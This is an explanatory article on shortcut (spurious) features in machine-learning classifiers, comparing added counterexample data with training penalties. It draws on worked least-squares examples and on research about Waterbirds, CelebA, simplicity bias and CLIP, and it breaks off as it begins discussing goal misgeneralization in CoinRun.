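# Adding training data versus penalising shortcut features as ways to make models robust

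## What is a shortcut, and what are the two ways to stop a model relying on one?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but does not determine it. A model that relies on a shortcut can classify the training examples correctly, but it fails when the feature no longer predicts the label, often on inputs that people find easy. The two broad ways to prevent this are to add training data in which the shortcut does not predict the label, and to change the training objective so that it penalises reliance on the shortcut.

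The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes training one on photographs in which most cows are in green pasture and most camels are in desert. The network learns to sort green landscapes from beige ones, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels stand on sand. With a hundred photographs of each animal, a rule that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 180 of the 200 right. The ground is the shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature. The shape of the animal is the core feature, which some papers call a causal or invariant feature. It determines the label and should keep predicting it wherever the model is used.

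A group is all the examples that share a label and a shortcut value, which here is the type of ground. The photographs form four groups: 90 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 90 camels on sand and 10 camels on grass. The 20 photographs in the two small groups are counterexamples, because predicting the animal from the ground gives the wrong answer for them. The grass rule is 90% accurate on average but 0% accurate on cows on sand, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 0%. Worst-group accuracy is the standard measure of reliance on a known shortcut.

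Ordinary training exerts little pressure against such a rule. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error over the $n$ training examples and nothing else:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Each photograph counts equally, so the 180 that fit the grass rule outweigh the 20 that do not. Examples that a model already classifies well also contribute very little to further updates, as Yunis explains in the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Once the network classifies 90 cows correctly from the grass, those 90 pictures do little to teach it what a cow looks like.

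The harm appears under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal version. Split the input into a core part $x^c$ and a shortcut part $x^s$. A model is potentially vulnerable if such a split exists with

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

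Cows have the same shapes in both places, but the share standing on grass changes, say from 90% inland to 20% on the coast.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, uses the example of sorting pictures of birds into water and land species, where the background is a spurious feature. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from those that arise only in collecting the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on pictures of one class. Better data collection can remove the signature but not the correlation between waterbirds and water, which would still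 appear in a representative sample.

### Why a test on similar data cannot reveal a shortcut

People usually test a model on a random sample of the collected examples, held back from training. In the cow example, the held-back photographs have the same 90% pattern as the rest, so the grass rule scores about 90% on them too. A model that used only shape and misclassified one animal in ten would get the same score, so the score doesn't show which rule a model uses.

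*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. It brought together failures that separate fields had studied under different names. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but guessed at random once the researchers controlled for location. The paper also described a real pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training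 data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Shuffling also destroys evidence that could have exposed the shortcut. Suppose the cow photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. Each country is then an environment, a part of the data gathered under its own conditions, and the shortcut may relate to the label differently in each. Data from one hospital or camera can also be an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the gap between 80% and 90% is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable, and so a reason to discard that link. Pooling and shuffling the photographs merges the two percentages into one, so the gap is lost.

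Backgrounds in real photographs contain a good deal of this kind of information. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested this with nine classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained only on backgrounds reached around 40–50% accuracy on ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for random guessing.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires data that records the shortcut for every example. Much of the research uses two image collections for this, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still uses both.

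In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other birds are labelled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lakes) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, while the rest have the opposite background.

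CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to say whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The correlation between gender and blond hair occurs naturally in the photographs.

| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Dark-haired man | 66,874 |
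| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond man | 1,387 |
| Total | 4,795 | Total | 162,770 |

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, and *ExMap* (2024) give the same counts for Waterbirds. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* gives 3,486 and 1,069 for the two large groups, which puts twelve images in the other large group but leaves the total unchanged. LaBonte and colleagues also note that some Waterbirds labels are known to be wrong, so small differences between methods on this dataset deserve some caution.

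The two shortcuts have different structures. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading equally often for both types of bird. In CelebA, dark-haired people are split almost evenly between women and men, but only 5.7% of blond people are men. A model that labelled every man dark-haired would be correct for 98% of the men.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each dataset in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, it was 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst groups. Large networks can do this by memorising the few exceptions to the shortcut, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes, but this does not help them classify new exceptions.

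The averages stay high because the failing groups are small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still average close to 99%. Sagawa and colleagues split the backgrounds evenly in the test set so that it had enough of the rare combinations to measure, then weighted the group results by their training proportions to get the average. They also balanced the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. An ordinary random split would leave the validation set skewed, and they expect this would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

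Researchers also use a 100% version of Waterbirds, which *AIM* (2025) describes alongside the original. Every training bird in this version has the matching background, so there are no counterexamples, and nothing in the images and labels favours the bird over the scenery.

### Adding data or changing the objective

The first strategy changes the training examples but not the training objective. Developers could photograph cows and camels in unusual places, or cut the animals out and paste them onto random backgrounds. With 80 more cows on sand and 80 more camels on grass, all four groups would hold 90 pictures, and the grass rule would be right only half the time. Minimising the average error would then favour the animal's shape. Any training method can use the new pictures, and a broad enough collection may also remove shortcuts that nobody had thought of. However, someone has to know which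 combinations of features are missing or else collect all of them, and the number of combinations doubles with each two-valued feature, so ten such features make 1,024.

The second strategy keeps the examples and adds a shortcut penalty, which is a term added to the training loss, or a change to it, that makes reliance on a shortcut costly. In its simplest form training minimises

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{reliance on the shortcut},$$

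where the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily reliance counts. One family of methods measures reliance by how strongly background pixels influence the output. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) is a recent example of a different kind, which places the penalty on the network's internal representation of the image. A penalty needs no new photographs, and that matters where counterexamples are rare or expensive. It does need a workable measure of reliance. Somebody must therefore know what the shortcut is, or have some way of inferring it, and a badly aimed penalty will suppress information that the model needed.

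*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts remedies into three stages, and these two strategies belong to the first two. Methods at the dataset stage try to remove the correlation from the data. Methods at the model stage leave the correlation in the data and try to keep the model from learning it. Methods at the third stage, inference, correct the behaviour of a model already in use, for instance by adapting a language model's prompts. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) groups methods slightly differently. Its first two categories are methods that change the data and methods that change how the model learns its features. The third is repairs to a model that has already been trained, such as fine-tuning it on carefully chosen examples, and a separate category covers methods built for unusual settings.

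Reweighting makes some training examples count for more in the loss without collecting new ones, so it doesn't fit neatly into either strategy. If each of the 20 counterexamples counts nine times, the grass rule's weighted score drops to 50%, as it did with the 160 extra photographs. Jiang and colleagues classify reweighting under data, while the Darmstadt survey classifies it under the model. Both choices are defensible because giving an example more weight is equivalent, averaged over the random draws of training, to showing it more often.

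Counting the same ten cows nine times adds no new examples, though. When LaBonte and colleagues used heavier weights or more frequent sampling to balance blond against dark hair in CelebA, worst-group accuracy collapsed over a long training run. They believe the network overfitted to the few blond men. Reweighting is impossible on the 100% version of Waterbirds because it has no counterexamples to weight.

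*Taming Spurious Correlations*, a summary of Correct-N-Contrast from the education company deeplearning.ai, draws the plainest contrast between adding data and changing the objective. Correct-N-Contrast trains a network to represent images of the same class alike even when their backgrounds differ. According to the summary, the method guides the model away from harmful features, whereas earlier approaches tend to expand datasets to capture more variability. This oversimplifies the research literature, since Zhang and colleagues introduce their method by comparing it with reweighting and with techniques that infer the groups, not with dataset expansion.

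The summary is more accurate as a description of what developers do. Yunis describes the fallback similarly: developers keep collecting data until the training distribution covers every combination of features, and hope that the model learns varied features along the way. Yunis says this accurately reflects how developers now train large language models, where large and diverse data appears to matter most. Yunis presents the practice as brute force and argues for an alternative, but also gives a reason for it. Developers can mask the grass in pictures of cows, but in a general task such as language modelling it is often unclear what to mask.

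Geirhos and colleagues were already arguing in 2020 that simply enlarging a dataset, even by some orders of magnitude, rarely removes shortcut opportunities, because large datasets contain systematic biases too. They were less doubtful about altering training examples to block a particular shortcut, which had worked for networks that recognised objects by texture and ignored shape, among other cases.

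## Why does more data of the same kind leave a shortcut in place?

More data of the same kind lets a model estimate the pattern in that data more precisely, and the shortcut is part of the pattern. In a model small enough to solve by hand, reliance on the shortcut depends on how often the shortcut points to the wrong label and how clearly the core feature shows the right one, not on the number of examples. The way neural networks train can also make them rely on the shortcut, even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

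### A worked example

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, with equal numbers of each. The core feature $c$ is a noisy measurement of the animal's shape, $c = y + \text{noise}$, where the noise has mean zero and variance $v$. The shortcut $s$ is the ground, $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. It equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, independently of the noise. The correlation between the shortcut and the label is then $r = 2p - 1$, which is 0 when the ground carries no information about the animal and 1 when the ground always matches it.

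The model computes the score $w_c c + w_s s$ and answers "cow" when the score is positive. Least squares, a simple form of ordinary training, chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the score and the label. Over a large sample, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - w_c c - w_s s)^2\right].$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. Since $c^2$ averages $1 + v$, $s^2$ is always 1, $cy$ averages 1, and $sy$ and $cs$ both average $r$, the two conditions are

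$$(1+v)\,w_c + r\,w_s = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r\,w_c + w_s = r.$$

The second gives $w_s = r(1 - w_c)$. Substituting this into the first gives

$$w_s = \frac{r v}{D}, \qquad w_c = \frac{1 - r^2}{D}, \qquad D = 1 + v - r^2.$$

Neither formula depends on the number of examples, so a bigger sample only brings the fitted weights closer to the values the formulas give. The weight on the shortcut stays above zero as long as the core feature is at all noisy and the ground matches the animal more than half the time. A similar theorem holds for language models that learn from people's choices between answers.

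If $v = 1$ and $p = 0.95$, then $r = 0.9$, $w_s$ is about 0.76 and $w_c$ is about 0.16. If the noise follows a bell curve, the model is right about 100% of the time where the shortcut holds and about 0% of the time on counterexamples, so its overall accuracy is 95%. A model that used only the animal's shape would be right 84% of the time in both cases.

Fitting with squared error exaggerates the drop in accuracy on counterexamples. The most accurate rule possible for these data, which logistic regression approaches as the sample grows, uses the score $2c + 2.94s$. It is right on 96% of images overall and 32% of counterexamples. The 32% is better than zero but far below 84%, and more data of the same kind will not raise it.

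### What changes the answer

Suppose the training set has 1,000 images, 950 where the ground matches the animal and 50 counterexamples. The table gives the least-squares weights after various changes, and each pair's accuracy on new images.

| Change to the training set or objective | $w_s$ | $w_c$ | Accuracy where the shortcut holds | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.16 | 100% | 0% |
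| Ten times the data, same mix | 0.76 | 0.16 | 100% | 0% |
| 400 more counterexamples | 0.19 | 0.47 | 92% | 72% |
| 900 more counterexamples (full balance) | 0 | 0.50 | 84% | 84% |
| Penalty of $10w_s^2$ | 0.04 | 0.48 | 86% | 82% |
| Penalty of $10w_c^2$ | 0.88 | 0.02 | 100% | 0% |
| Clearer core feature ($v = 0.1$) | 0.31 | 0.66 | 100% | 95% |

Collecting 9,000 more images with the original mix cuts the random error in the weights to about a third but changes nothing else. Collecting 400 counterexamples instead lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.68 and raises accuracy on counterexamples from almost zero to 72%. When the data are fully balanced, $r$ is zero, so the shortcut gets no weight.

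The penalty gives nearly the same weights as balanced data without any new images. Adding $10w_s^2$ to the average squared error changes the second condition to $r w_c + 11 w_s = r$, which strongly discourages weight on the shortcut. As the penalty grows without limit, $w_s$ approaches 0 and $w_c$ approaches 0.5, the same as with balanced data. In this model, adding random noise of variance 10 to the recorded ground in the training data would also add exactly $10w_s^2$ to the average squared error, so the same remedy can be described as altered data or as a penalty.

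The penalty has to target the ground, because the same penalty on the core feature makes the model rely more on the ground. Fully balancing the data and penalising the ground both reduce average accuracy on the original mix of images, from 95% to 84% and 86% respectively, because the ground was a useful cue in that mix.

Measuring the core feature more precisely improves accuracy on counterexamples more than any of these remedies. Reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 raises that accuracy to 95% with no remedy, even though 95% of the images still have matching ground. In practice, this might mean taking sharper photographs or cropping closer to the animal. More images of the same quality would not have this effect.

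### Balancing by reweighting

Reweighting the 1,000 images so that each of the 50 counterexamples counts 19 times imitates full balance. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule, which weights each example by $1/\hat{p}_g$, where $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of training examples in group $g$. Averaged over the population, the weighted loss equals the loss on balanced data, so the same least-squares model minimises both, with a weight of 0 on the ground and 0.5 on the shape.

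What differs is precision. The usual measure of how much information a weighted sample carries is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

$$\frac{(950 \times 1 + 50 \times 19)^2}{950 \times 1^2 + 50 \times 19^2} = \frac{1{,}900^2}{19{,}000} = 190.$$

The 1,000 reweighted images therefore provide about as much statistical information as 190 balanced ones, because 50 of them carry so much of the weight. Collecting the 900 missing counterexamples would give 1,900 balanced images. A larger sample of the same kind does help here, because the reweighting has already changed the target. With 10,000 reweighted images, the model would have as much information as 1,900 balanced ones provide.

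### Noise in the label

In the worked example, the ground is useful because it compensates for noise in the measurement of shape. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied a different case, where the model has the core feature exactly but the label contains random noise. Once the model has the core feature, the shortcut adds no information about the label. They proved that plain least squares does not, on average, learn to rely on the shortcut, however strongly the shortcut and the core feature are correlated.

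When Bombari and Mondelli added ridge regularisation, a common penalty on the squared size of all the weights, reliance on the shortcut returned. Developers usually choose the strength of this penalty by testing on held-out data similar to the training data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, for sufficiently large samples and under some conditions on the features, the strength that performs best on that test falls in a range where the model relies on the shortcut and would rely on it more if the penalty were stronger. They also showed that one type of network with many more parameters than training examples behaves like ridge regression even without an explicit penalty. A plain two-layer network trained on coloured digits also relied substantially on colour with almost no regularisation.

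In the worked example, by contrast, a ridge penalty of $10(w_c^2 + w_s^2)$ raises accuracy on counterexamples from about 0% to 51%. Whether a general penalty on the size of the weights helps depends on where the noise is, so it is no substitute for a shortcut penalty.

### Simplicity bias

The formula for $w_s$ gives zero when the core feature has no noise. People can identify the bird in most Waterbirds photographs, so the core feature there seems to have little noise, and the formula would predict little reliance on the background. Ordinary training still produces networks that rely on it, so something in the training process must also favour the shortcut.

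One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step that reduces the loss on a batch of examples. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined how simple a feature is by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to make the best use of it. If a single threshold on the feature separates the classes, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

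They then built datasets in which simple and complex features both predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled one kind of feature at a time between test examples. The network's performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one.

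An image version stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. The photographs could be classified on their own, since one of these networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on them alone.

In the most telling experiment, Shah and colleagues lowered the simple feature's accuracy to 95%, while each complex feature, with seven alternating bands, predicted the label 100% of the time. Networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% from the same number of examples, so a shortage of data did not explain the failure. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and two other training settings did not fix it either. On the datasets in the paper, neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training,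 which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, made the networks use the complex features.

This evidence comes from artificial data. Applying it to real shortcuts relies on the hypothesis that they are usually simple, which is plausible for backgrounds and colours. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define the bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that such networks have it.

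Fully balancing the data may also help less in a neural network than in the worked example. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, simply because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

### Failure with a clear core feature

A model can rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut is no simpler than the core feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied only tasks that ought to be easy. The core feature determines the label perfectly and can separate the classes with a straight boundary, while the shortcut is right only some of the time. Linear classifiers still relied on the shortcut, for two separate reasons.

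The first reason, which Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew, concerns the size of the weights. Given enough time, gradient descent on separable data approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. Finding that classifier is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On two standard image datasets, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to do this grow with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

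A classifier can use the core feature for every example, which needs weights of size $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. It can also use the shortcut for the majority and the core feature for the few counterexamples, which needs core weights of only $\|w_{\min}\|$. The second option is cheaper when counterexamples are rare. For a shortcut with values of $\pm 1$, they proved that

$$w_s \geq 1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}.$$

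If the ratio is 0.04, the weight on the shortcut is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose score was 1. More data of the same kind increases both quantities in the ratio. If the necessary weights grow as a fixed power of the number of examples, collecting ten times as many examples from every group leaves the ratio unchanged.

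The second reason, statistical skew, concerns training time. If the worked example has no noise, so that $c = y$, the widest-margin classifier ignores the ground. At the start of training, however, all examples have about the same loss, and the first step changes the weight on the shortcut in proportion to $2p - 1$ and the weight on the core feature in proportion to 1. With $p = 0.95$, these changes are in the ratio 0.9 to 1, so the model starts out relying almost equally on both features.

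Later training steps reduce the shortcut's share of the score very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The share decreases roughly as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so halving it means squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by making two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new information and left the geometry of the data unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

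### Large networks and memorisation

Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more than enough capacity to memorise the examples their general rule gets wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues propose that training favours the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise.

In the worked example, this would favour the ground. Shape alone gives the wrong answer for about 159 of the 1,000 images and the ground does for 50, so a network that uses the ground has about 109 fewer images to memorise. With 10,000 images the numbers are about 1,590 and 500, so the preference remains. The paper's theoretical model is close to this example, with extra noise inputs that let a classifier memorise individual images. Sagawa and colleagues proved that in this setting a sufficiently large classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the group it does worst on when the majority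 is large enough and the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature.

The experiments balanced the groups by reweighting and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network reached 74.4% accuracy on the worst group. Wide networks that fitted every training example fell below 40% on that measure, although their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.4% for a small model and at best 57.6% for the large ones.

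Reweighting loses its effect here because of the widest-margin result. When an unregularised linear model can fit all the examples, long training leads to the same classifier whatever positive weights the examples have, so counting a counterexample 19 times does not change the final classifier. The equivalence between reweighting and balanced data therefore holds for the target in the worked example, but it can fail for a large network trained to fit every example.

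Sagawa and colleagues got better results by randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until all four groups were the size of the smallest. This kept only 3.4% of CelebA, yet a large network trained on the remainder reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, 10.5 points above the best small network trained with reweighting on all the data. Average accuracy was about the same. In the worked example, discarding images would leave 100, fewer than the 190 that reweighting is worth, so least squares would favour reweighting. Large networks did better with discarding because removing majority examples also removes the memorisation that put the core feature at a disadvantage.

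### A proof that the shortcut comes first

The results of Nagarajan and colleagues are for linear classifiers, which cannot build new features from their inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network, which can. Each input is a list of $d$ entries, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two entries differ and $-1$ if they match (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule). Neither of these entries predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn the combination. The third entry is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining entries are noise.

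Every training step used a fresh batch, so longer training also meant more data. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network learns in this order:

1. In a very short opening phase, the weights line up so that the shortcut can start to grow.
2. The shortcut's weights grow exponentially. The core feature's weights can also grow, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this phase, the network predicts from the shortcut on almost every input.
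3. Most examples now have the right answer by a wide margin and contribute little to further updates. The large shortcut weights also suppress the growth of the core feature's weights exponentially.

By the end of the third phase, the network has trained on enough examples that it would have learned XOR without the shortcut. But as $d$ increases, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut holds and 0% on counterexamples. In one version of the theorem, the network trains on far more data than it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut and still fails to learn it, partly because very small initial weights slow the learning of XOR further.

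The full proof applies only when the share of counterexamples shrinks toward zero as $d$ increases. Results are better when that share is constant. In simulations with 100 entries and batches of 5,000, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, after some 2.5 million examples, provided that counterexamples were common enough. The network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly by using one set of neurons for XOR and another for the shortcut, which never disappeared.

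LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with an idealised analysis of a single neuron, in which the core feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.28 when 5% of the examples are counterexamples and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning is about three times slower at 1%. More data of the same kind can therefore help when the core feature is perfectly predictive and counterexamples keep arriving. But the rate of learning depends on the share of counterexamples, and nothing in this process removes the shortcut.

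### The learning rate

If a model's reliance on a shortcut depends partly on how training proceeds, changing the training settings should change that reliance even when the data stay the same. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* tested this with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In one dataset of handwritten digits, colour matched the digit's class in 97.5% of the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. A ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 86.4% across the learning rates tested, and larger rates generally did better. The accuracy of a small fully connected network varied much less, from 72.7% to 76.1%.

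The proposed explanation is that large training steps automatically reweight the data. They make the network's weights grow quickly, which makes its predictions more confident. While the network still follows the shortcut, it is confidently wrong on counterexamples, and the usual classification loss is high for confident errors. Suppose a network follows the shortcut on the 1,000 images of the worked example, with a margin of 1 on every answer, right or wrong. The 50 counterexamples then account for about 18% of the total loss. If all the margins grow to 5, the counterexamples account for about 97%, and the next steps go almost entirely toward correcting them.

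The measurements fit this account, since test accuracy rose and fell with the peak share of the loss that came from counterexamples during training. The paper acknowledges that they do not provide a complete theory of how the networks learn. The benefit also varies. On a ten-class version of the stacked digits and photographs, with 10% counterexamples, a ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%. On CelebA, a larger pretrained network's worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%. Shah and colleagues had found that varying the learning rate on their artificial data did not change reliance on the shortcut. Like reweighting, the proposed mechanism needs counterexamples to work.

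## When does added data remove a shortcut, and when does it create one?

Added data removes a shortcut when it contains enough examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Developers can get such examples by collecting a wider range of natural data, building counterexamples, or editing existing examples. Each approach has had mixed results in experiments. Added data can also create a shortcut, most easily when developers merge datasets that look different and have different proportions of each label.

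### Broader natural data

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known case of robustness from broad data. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and it classifies a picture by finding the description that fits best, such as "a photo of a flamingo". Earlier classifiers trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of ordinary photographs, did badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects, while CLIP did much better.

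In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared about 200 ImageNet models on naturally shifted test sets. They measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on the shifted pictures than its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. Most techniques for improving robustness did not increase it. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that left most of the accuracy gap between ordinary and shifted pictures. According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness advantage in 2022 to the distribution of its training images, and ruled out the number of images, the captions and the training objective.

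The variety of photographs might have taught CLIP more dependable features, or the training set might have contained many sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested a narrow version of the second explanation by removing the training images most similar to the test images. Performance barely fell, so near-duplicates could not explain the result.

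Mayilvahanan and colleagues then measured how many renditions that filter had missed. They labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The images came from LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million web images that researchers use to train their own CLIP models. At least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The filtered training set from 2023 still contained at least 6.4%, or about 12 million. A CLIP model trained on 57 million natural photographs and no renditions did noticeably worse on renditions.

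CLIP's strength on sketches therefore came largely from training on sketches. This is good enough for a developer who only needs a model that works on sketches, but it gives less reason to expect good results on kinds of images missing from the web.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, plus sketches of cats, can recognise sketches of dogs. Adding a style to the training data did not always help with classes missing from that style. Where it did, the network used more of the same internal features for both styles.

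Backgrounds are closer to the cow and camel problem. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal from wildlife photographs shared on iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and measured how accurately one CLIP model recognised each animal against each background. They kept 45 animals for which accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background where the model did best went into an easy group (7,174 in total), and those with the background where it did worst went into a hard group (5,926). The model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% on grass. It recognised 88% of vultures against the sky and 42% in trees.

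The table gives the drop in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group, in percentage points, for two sizes of network trained on different collections.

| Training data | Approximate size | Drop, smaller network (ViT-B/16) | Drop, larger network (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's own data | 400 million | 16.5 | 15.1 |
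| DataComp-1B (filtered for quality) | 1 billion | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B (filtered for quality) | 2 billion | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by less than two points. Even that may overstate the benefit of the larger collection, because a model trained on LAION-400M helped select the difficult photographs. The larger network's drop was 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B and 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B, which is twice the size. Bigger networks trained on the same data also did better. With LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points to 10.6 for the largest network tested.

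Other measurements fit this pattern. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling true members of a class from misleading look-alikes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds and found that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, a modified model trained on only 12 million image-text pairs, was less sensitive to the background.

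ImageNet classifiers lose less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP models do, but Wang and colleagues chose the photographs because a CLIP model failed on them. The comparison shows that CLIP has shortcuts of its own, but it can't settle which family of models relies on shortcuts more. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a fall in accuracy need not mean the model was using the background. Vultures in trees might also be smaller in the frame or in less familiar poses. After analysing which parts of the images drove CLIP's predictions, the paper concludes that splitting photographs by accuracy is not enough to diagnose reliance on the background.

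### Targeted counterexamples

Deliberately collecting counterexamples can take far less data. The clearest demonstration comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, of 10, for reaching a coin.

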